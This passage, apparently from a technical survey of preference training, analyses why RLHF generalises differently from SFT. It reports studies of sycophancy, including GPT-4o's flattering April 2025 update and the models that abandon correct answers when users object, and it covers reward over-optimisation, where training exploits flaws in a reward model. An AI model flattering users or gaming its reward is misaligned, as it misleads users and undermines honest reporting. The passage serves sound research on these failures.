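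Overall ratings had the same weakness. A separate group scored each output from 1 to 5 for quality, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the output sounded. In another test, Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other kind of error, and that factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model fitted to such scores would learn to penalize a confident error less than an honest refusal.

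They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs people rated equally good. That fits the concern, but the models differed in too many other ways for us to conclude that RLHF was the cause.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with the person asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or endorse their mistaken beliefs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its source in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices.

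Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal. The labels therefore rewarded both truth and agreement, which conflict when the user is wrong.

The researchers tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a persuasive response that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeable response above the bare correction 95% of the time. The correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable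 as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging responses to someone else's mistaken belief, so wanting to hear their own views confirmed can't fully explain their choices.

Some forms of sycophancy in Claude increased during reinforcement learning with this preference model, while best-of-N selection reduced others. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and SFT also contribute to it.

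OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

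OpenAI released the update after automatic evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. None of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The user trial could not have done so, because it measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged. OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

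### How a small bias in the labels grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which preference training increases agreement with false beliefs. Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model agrees with probability $p$. For the best generator under the RLHF objective, the probability changes by

$$p_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

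where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that agree and $m_0$ is its average over those that correct the user. Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight on the KL penalty. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose raters prefer agreeing with a false claim to correcting it by 60% to 40%, so that the reward for agreeing is 0.41 points higher. If the starting model agrees with the claim 20% of the time, training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises this to 36%, and $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 94%.

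Average rewards can be misleading when training optimizes strongly for reward. Suppose that every correction has a reward of 0.5, while one agreeable response in ten has a reward of 2 and the other nine have 0. Corrections score better on average, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to reduce agreement. With $\beta = 2$, it does so slightly, from 20% to 19%, but with $\beta = 0.5$, it raises agreement to 37% because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare high-reward responses.

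Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeable and 64 corrective responses to each. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeable responses had the higher average reward. As N grew, best-of-N selection made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

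They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with a false claim. It subtracts $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of each agreeable response whenever $m_1 > m_0$, which is 0.43 points in the example with rare high scorers. They did not train a model with this change, which would require reliably detecting both that the user is wrong and that the response agrees.

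This theory explains how preference training can amplify sycophancy, but much of the sycophancy may exist before that training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Each cell gives the sycophancy score after SFT and then after preference training.

| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
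| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates or avoids challenging the user in personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models used DPO or a related method, so the results don't rule out a larger effect from reinforcement learning on users' ratings, as in GPT-4o. They do show that SFT doesn't protect against sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also finds only a modest bias in three preference datasets. People chose the more validating response somewhat more often, but in many of those cases agreeing with the user was appropriate.

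### The over-optimisation law

Even with perfect raters, a reward model would still overrate some outputs, and training would favour those outputs. Qualcomm's captioner wrote overlong captions because these earned more reward, and OpenAI's Reddit summaries got worse when the model was optimised too strongly against its reward model. Measuring this decline precisely requires a great many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called its score the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimised a generator against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

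The gold reward first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the generator and its starting model, and set the starting model's reward to zero. The gold reward $R$ followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The positive constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ measures how much the first steps of optimisation improve true quality, and $b$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, it peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and bends down more gently.

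Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

For a given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with or without the KL penalty, so in these runs the penalty worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

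DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. One remedy is to combine several reward models so that an output must satisfy all of them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) lists this among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation.

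The gold reward model stands in for human judgment, including its errors. If people preferred confident mistakes, a reward model trained on their choices would score those mistakes highly, and the gold curve would keep rising as they became more common. Better proxies let training increase human approval for longer, but they don't correct the raters' errors.

### Checkable rewards, better raters and faulty references

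Developers can avoid using a reward model on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes how Nvidia trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models with SFT, then RLHF, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In early experiments, adding maths prompts to the RLHF stage lowered scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2%. The team removed prompts about maths and competitive programming from RLHF and left those subjects to later stages, where programs checked the answers.

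The loss was small, and the report gives no margin of error for it. RLHF on the remaining prompts improved maths and programming scores, apparently by making the models less repetitive and wordy, so they wasted less of their limited response length. Human preferences were useful for improving how the models wrote, even in subjects where the team did not trust raters to judge whether an answer was right.

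Checkable rewards don't cover most of what people ask assistants, and they don't necessarily reduce sycophancy elsewhere. Two of Yang and colleagues' models had a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. During this stage, the tendency of one of them, OLMo, to side with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

For everything else, better raters can help, but giving them more time probably matters more. Hosking and colleagues recommend using a selected group of trained annotators with an incentive to be accurate, or carefully combining several people's judgments. OpenAI had already gained a great deal from training the contractors in its summarisation study. But Wen and colleagues also trained and screened their evaluators and paid them for accuracy, and the evaluators still accepted many wrong answers. People also produced the correct answers to that study's reading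 questions, but they worked in groups of three to five with no time limit.

Raters could also get help, for example from a second model that criticises the answer, writes test cases or argues the other side. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested such help on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here.

Training on references instead would not remove human error either. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowd workers marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written references, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% of the outputs from four models. That ranking is doubtful, because the same kind of crowd worker missed most of the errors in confident text, and the models may have sounded more confident than the human writers. Wen and colleagues' SFT model was trained on human-written arguments, and evaluators accepted more than 40% of its wrong answers to the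 reading questions before any RLHF.

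## Why preferences and references generalise differently

References and preference labels both contain human errors, but these errors lead to different behaviour under SFT and preference training. We can see why by comparing what each method would produce with perfect training, unlimited data and a model that could represent any distribution of outputs.

### The two optima

Let $p(y|x)$ be the probability that a reference for input $x$ is the output $y$. Averaged over all possible references, the SFT loss is

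$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Training can't change the entropy $H(p)$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible SFT model therefore reproduces the distribution of the references.

For preference training, take the formula that gives the reward in terms of the best generator $\pi^*$ and substitute it into the RLHF objective. The objective becomes

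$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator, so the maximum is at $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$, where each output's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. How often people write an output affects this probability only through the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Suppose a starting model writes three kinds of summary, and $\beta = 1$. The table shows the effect of preference training when raters notice that the false summary is false and when they don't.

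| Summary | Starting probability | Reward, falsehood noticed | Probability after training | Reward, falsehood missed | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 2 | 61% | 2 | 37% |
| Mediocre | 50% | 1 | 37% | 1 | 23% |
| False | 20% | −1 | 2% | 2.5 | 41% |

In the first case, the three weights are $0.3e^2 = 2.22$, $0.5e^1 = 1.36$ and $0.2e^{-1} = 0.07$, and dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities. Preference training almost eliminates the false summary, which the starting model wrote a fifth of the time. In the second case, the false summary becomes the most common of the three. With $\beta = 0.5$, its probability would reach 60%.

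An SFT model repeats a mistake in its references about as often as the mistake appears in the data, while a mistake in the reward can make a rare fault common. The persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study show how raters can introduce mistakes into the reward.

Training data covers only some inputs. To do well on a new input, an SFT model must have learned what people would write, and a preference-trained model must have learned what people would prefer. The competing explanations differ mainly on which of these is easier to learn from limited data.

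### Why a reward model seems unnecessary

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins with a puzzle about RLHF: in theory, training the generator directly on the preference pairs, as DPO does, should work at least as well. A reward model gets all its information about human preferences from the preference labels. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, it can lose some of that information but can't add any. Sampling new outputs from the generator doesn't add any either, because the reward model supplies their labels.

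They prove that the two routes produce the same generator under certain conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the generator can represent the same scoring functions, where a generator's score for an output is its log-probability. Fitting the preference labels then selects the same function $\hat r$ whether the reward model or the generator is trained on them. In the version without a starting model, the goal of reinforcement learning is a generator whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. Since $\hat r$ is already the log-probability of a generator, reinforcement learning recovers that generator. A second theorem shows that, with a starting model, RLHF and DPO coincide if the generator can represent the ideal solution. Both theorems assume perfect optimisation.

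These theorems compare RLHF and DPO, which both use preference labels, and don't imply that RLHF matches SFT on references. They are still relevant to generalisation because they show that any advantage of RLHF over DPO must come from something not included in the idealised theory.

Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO outperformed offline DPO on OpenAI's Reddit summaries, using Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Their offline method was ordinary DPO on the human-labelled pairs. For the online method, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the generator, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those. As judged by GPT-4o, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference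 data. Online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Because both methods used the same DPO loss and the same settings, the experiment rules out many ordinary explanations. The researchers tested several others:

| Possible cause of the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training keeps the generator closer to its starting model | Use the same kind of penalty in both methods | The gap remained |
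| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the training data by adding more posts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only pairs from the SFT model, labelled by GPT-4o | Online training still improved the offline DPO model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar outputs | Compare their accuracy on familiar pairs too | They were also more accurate there |

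The last result doesn't solve the puzzle, because it leaves unexplained why a separate reward model predicted human choices better than DPO's implicit one, even on familiar data, when both had learned from the same labels.

### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good judge is simpler than a good generator, so a network can learn it from fewer examples. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall. Producing a route requires choosing which way to turn at every point. RLHF first learns the simple judge, then uses reinforcement learning to search for a generator whose outputs the judge scores highly. DPO has to learn the more complicated generator directly from the labels.

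If this is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is no easier than generating. One of two tests of this shortened the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, and online training improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point.

The second test used summaries of normal length but ranked them with ROUGE-L, which measured their overlap with the preferred summary of each post in the human-labelled data. A perfect judge would need a lookup table of all these preferred summaries, and a generator with that table could copy them. Online training did not improve the score. Another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the models had not yet reached the maximum score.

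These are good tests because the hypothesis could have failed them. But each change had effects besides removing the advantage of judging. Two-word summaries limit how much better one model can be than another. A reward model can't infer the exact wording of a stored summary it has never seen, so its rankings may have been too inaccurate to help. In another experiment, reward models much smaller than the generator did almost as well at best-of-N selection as reward models of the same size as the generator, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them.

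The hypothesis fits several earlier comparisons. Kirk and colleagues' reward model kept most of its accuracy when moved from Reddit posts to news, while the SFT model's summaries got worse. SFT also did well on software calls, where judging an output requires knowing nearly the exact answer. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to judge answers they could not easily check, and preference training worked less well.

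Other results need a different explanation. In translation, preference training with CPO used no separate reward model and still beat SFT on the preferred outputs. RLSR beat SFT on most tests with a reward computed from the same references, so it did not learn a simple judge from human choices.

### Two challenges to this explanation

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a generator can learn to judge outputs accurately without having to learn to generate good ones. They therefore dispute the step in the argument that says DPO's judge is less accurate because it must learn to do both. DPO uses the generator itself as the judge, and its score for an output is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which training has changed that output's probability. To score every correct answer at least $\delta$ points above every wrong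 one, the generator need not raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta = 1$, a model that finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts could learn to score every correct answer above every wrong one and still find a correct answer fewer than three times in a billion attempts.

They demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, the DPO-style judge was right on 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it produced no correct routes when used as a generator.

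Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of DPO-style judges to their sensitivity to wording. A separate reward model scores an output from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for sentences with the same meaning. DPO uses the probabilities of individual tokens. Making one phrase more likely can make a synonym less likely in the same position, so a good paraphrase can get a lower score.

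In a simple test, researchers trained a separate reward model and a DPO-style judge to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the reward model stayed perfect, while the DPO-style judge was right only about 2% of the time, almost completely reversing its preferences. In more realistic tests, with training on general chat, separate reward models also did better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. But they had no consistent advantage when the subject changed from chat to maths or code, where the DPO-style judge did as well or better.

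This weakens one piece of evidence for Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, because sensitivity to wording could explain why their separate reward models were more accurate. It does not affect the rest of the evidence. The Hamiltonian experiment shows that a model can fit its preference labels perfectly and still be unable to generate a good output.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether RLHF or DPO performs better depends on whether the reward model or the generator is more limited. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent true preferences but the generator can't represent the ideal policy. DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the generator is capable but the reward model is too limited. Small experiments with GPT-2 agreed with both predictions.

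They prove that a reward model can have an advantage when data is limited, even if both models are capable enough. Suppose outputs have $d$ features but people care about only $k$ of them. After $n$ comparisons, the best reward-learning method has an error of order $(k\log d)/n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, these are about $345/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. DPO needs more data because a generator must account for the likely continuations of each token it chooses. Those continuations depend on the starting model, so a simple preference becomes a complicated target. The proof covers only outputs of two tokens, and the reward-learning method with the best guarantee would be slow to run at scale. A faster method has a weaker guarantee.

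### Learning from the model's own outputs

An offline dataset contains pairs from the models used to collect it. As the generator changes during training, it may start making mistakes that appear in none of those pairs. DPO constrains only the relative probability of the two outputs in a pair, so it can also shift probability unnoticed to outputs outside the dataset. On-policy training instead scores samples from the current generator, which include the outputs it now favours.

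Swamy and colleagues' information argument doesn't rule out this benefit. In principle, a perfect optimiser could use a reward model to find the best generator without sampling from it, but real training adjusts the model only on the examples it is given.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the SFT loss and changes only where the examples come from. The aim was to shorten a model's reasoning without making its answers worse. Training on examples that the current model had just generated quickly shortened its reasoning while maintaining accuracy, whereas training on fixed datasets shortened it only slightly and reduced accuracy substantially.

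*Is it RL or Data?* found that three rounds of SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled each round, closed about 30% of GRPO's lead over SFT. This may understate the benefit of fresh samples, since GRPO took new ones at each of its 300 steps. SFT had the best of nine configurations while GRPO used a single existing recipe, so poor tuning of SFT does not explain GRPO's lead. A control that gave GRPO random rewards lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%, so fresh samples do not help without a meaningful reward.

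GRPO's gains also came mainly from making the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 98% of a set of test problems, slightly more than the GRPO models did. On hard problems, GRPO on the same prompts as the SFT runs raised single-attempt accuracy from 29% to 53%.

On-policy learning can't explain every success of preference training. In Kirk and colleagues' study, best-of-16 beat RLHF at summarisation without training the generator on its own outputs. On the same Reddit data, Karouzos and colleagues found that offline DPO did far better than GRPO and PPO. This shows that the choice of algorithm can matter more than whether training is on-policy, but it doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues, who used one algorithm for both conditions.

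### Learning from rejected outputs

SFT gives the model no examples of what to avoid. In translation out of English, SFT on the preferred translations brought no improvement, but adding the rejected ones to training did. SDXL got worse after SFT on preferred images but improved when training contrasted them with rejected ones.

A rejected output is only useful if the label says something the model doesn't already know, though. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a simplified form of SPIN, a method that treats each reference as preferred and the model's own output as rejected. On average, the rejected outputs contribute nothing to its updates, because

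$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Lowering the probability of everything the model writes, in proportion to how often it writes it, has no net effect, so the average update is exactly the same as in SFT. This holds for a linear loss but not for the logistic loss that DPO uses. Still, it suggests why human judgments of which outputs are bad matter more than simply having outputs to reject.

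*Aletheia* (2026), which studies how to train models that judge code, compares methods that use rejected wrong answers, fresh samples, both or neither, to try to separate the value of each. The models range from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, a method with wrong answers and partly fresh samples beat one with entirely fresh samples but no wrong answers. The advantage of fresh, correct samples over ordinary SFT shrank from 13.6% to 8.6% as the models grew. For the larger models, offline DPO gave good results with much less compute.

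Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found that on-policy training reduced forgetting even without wrong answers. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Wrong answers may help a model learn the new task, while training on its own samples keeps it close to what it could already do. Rejected outputs also can't explain the gains in Emu, which improved greatly with SFT on 2,000 selected images, or in BATON, which improved using human scores without pushing the model away from bad clips.

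### References of uneven quality

The simplest explanation is that the references were poor. SFT copies their faults, while preference labels let a model learn from the better outputs in a mixed collection. This probably explains much of the difference on Reddit, where contractors made the preference judgments and the references were casual summaries by forum users. It also explains why SFT on the same preferred images helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 but harmed SDXL.

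It doesn't explain why RLSR beat SFT on the same references, or why Chu and colleagues' SFT models did badly under new rules after training on correct answers. In Zhu and colleagues' translation experiment, replacing the references with the highest-rated translations didn't change the results of SFT, but training on comparisons made a difference.

A related explanation concerns the difficulty of the examples rather than their correctness. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* notes that SFT weights all examples equally, while reinforcement learning in effect concentrates on those of medium difficulty, because GRPO learns nothing when all its attempts at a prompt earn the same reward. In the paper's vision tasks, removing hard examples before SFT improved performance on unfamiliar data.

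*Is it RL or Data?* tested whether SFT would recover most of GRPO's advantage if it used only the 73 prompts, out of 100, that the original model solved sometimes but not always. Its author had predicted that it would, but SFT scored 2.7 points lower than with all 100 prompts. A drop of that size could be noise. The model was also learning from its own correct answers, most of which came from easier prompts, so the result may not apply to SFT on references someone else wrote.

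### Covering every answer or settling on one

SFT and RLHF minimise KL divergences in opposite directions. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\pi_\theta)$, which averages over the references, so the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to anything that people wrote. RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, which averages over the model's own outputs. This loss is high when the model produces outputs that are improbable under the target, and rises much less when the model leaves out a probable one. Researchers call the first loss mode-covering and the second mode-seeking.

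The direction doesn't matter if the model can match its target exactly. Suppose it can't. The target gives two good answers 49.95% each and a garbled one 0.1%, but a limited model can only do one of two things:

| What the limited model can do | SFT's divergence | RLHF's divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Give each of the three answers a third of the time | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| Give one good answer 98% of the time and the others 1% each | 1.61 | 0.64 |

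A model trained with SFT would learn the first option and produce garbled answers a third of the time, while one trained with RLHF would learn the second and nearly always give the same good answer. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that RLHF produced better but much less varied summaries of each post.

But the direction of the divergence can't explain the gap in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, because both of their methods used the same DPO loss. It also doesn't explain why preference rewards gave better summaries and captions than ROUGE or CIDEr when researchers optimised both kinds of reward in the same way. In the Olmo models, the SFT stages removed more diversity than the preference stages, apparently because the training examples were narrow.

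### What a reference-based score leaves out

Preferences and reference-based metrics differ even when the training algorithm is the same. A metric calculates a score $s(y, y^*)$ from an output and its reference, while a preference model calculates $r(x,y)$ from the input and the output. The metric therefore has two limitations.

A good output may not resemble the reference, such as a caption that correctly includes a sound the annotator left out. Comparing meanings, as RLSR does, helps with paraphrases but doesn't show whether an extra detail is true.

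A reference-based metric cannot score an output when the input has no reference. A preference model can score outputs for any number of new inputs, which is how OpenAI ran PPO for InstructGPT on prompts that nobody had labelled. This lets a developer train on the inputs that users send, including kinds that no one has written references for.

However, each reference contains new human information about its own input. A preference model has to extrapolate from judgments about other inputs. It may lack the information needed to detect mistakes on a new subject. It may also overrate a new kind of output, as OpenAI's reward model did when summaries became too different from those it was trained on. Biases in the original labels can also carry over to new inputs. If raters favoured confident wording on familiar topics, the model will probably reward it on unfamiliar ones, where a confident answer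 is more likely to be wrong. Giving the reward model a reference for the new input can help, as it did for LLaVA.

### The 2026 generalisation bounds

Two theoretical papers from early 2026 ask how well RLHF should carry over from training prompts to new ones. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, bound how far the trained generator falls short of the best possible one on new prompts from the same source. With $n$ training prompts, the shortfall is of order

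$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, so using four times as many prompts roughly halves the bound. It doesn't depend directly on the number of features that describe an output, which matters because language models use thousands.

The bound needs strong assumptions. The true reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, and the generator must have the same form as the RLHF optimum. The training prompts must also cover almost all the features that matter on new prompts, and the uncovered part must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. Most importantly, Li and colleagues assume that training uses the true rewards. The bound therefore leaves out errors by a reward model or its human raters, which are the main risks in practice.

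Training also has to run for long enough. For stochastic gradient ascent, the optimisation method closest to what developers use, the guarantee reaches this rate after about $n^4$ steps, which is a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts. Real training presumably needs far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show this. The supporting experiments are simulations with up to 32 features and no language model.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow for a learned reward. They bound the difference between the score a developer measures, using the reward model and a limited sample, and the true value of the RLHF objective:

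$$\text{difference} \;\le\; \text{sampling error} + C\sqrt{L} + \text{clipping error}$$

The sampling error shrinks as the developer tests more prompts. Developers often cap extreme values of the KL penalty to keep training stable, which slightly changes the objective and causes the clipping error. In the middle term, $L$ is the reward model's average squared error on the kind of data it learned from, and $C$ measures how much that error can grow when the prompts and outputs change. $C$ is at most the product of one factor for the prompts and one for the outputs.

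Suppose that 90% of the labelled prompts are Reddit posts and 10% are news articles, but users send equal numbers of each. The factor for the prompts is

$$\sqrt{0.9\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^2 + 0.1\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^2} \approx 1.67$$

The factor for the outputs works the same way. If training changes the generator on every prompt as it did in the example where raters missed the falsehood, this factor is about 1.17. With the two factors combined, the reward model's typical error could almost double. Collecting new labels on the current model's outputs and on users' prompts would bring both factors closer to 1.

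If none of the labelled prompts were news articles, $C$ would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing. This was the case in OpenAI's test, where a reward model trained only on Reddit comparisons still judged news summaries about as well as people did. The theory therefore can't explain the best-known example of preferences generalising to a new domain. That transfer presumably relied on knowledge from pretraining about what summaries have in common, which the bound leaves out.

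$L$ is also unknown in practice, because it measures error against the true reward rather than the raters' choices. A reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would still have a large $L$ if the raters had preferred a false summary to a good one.
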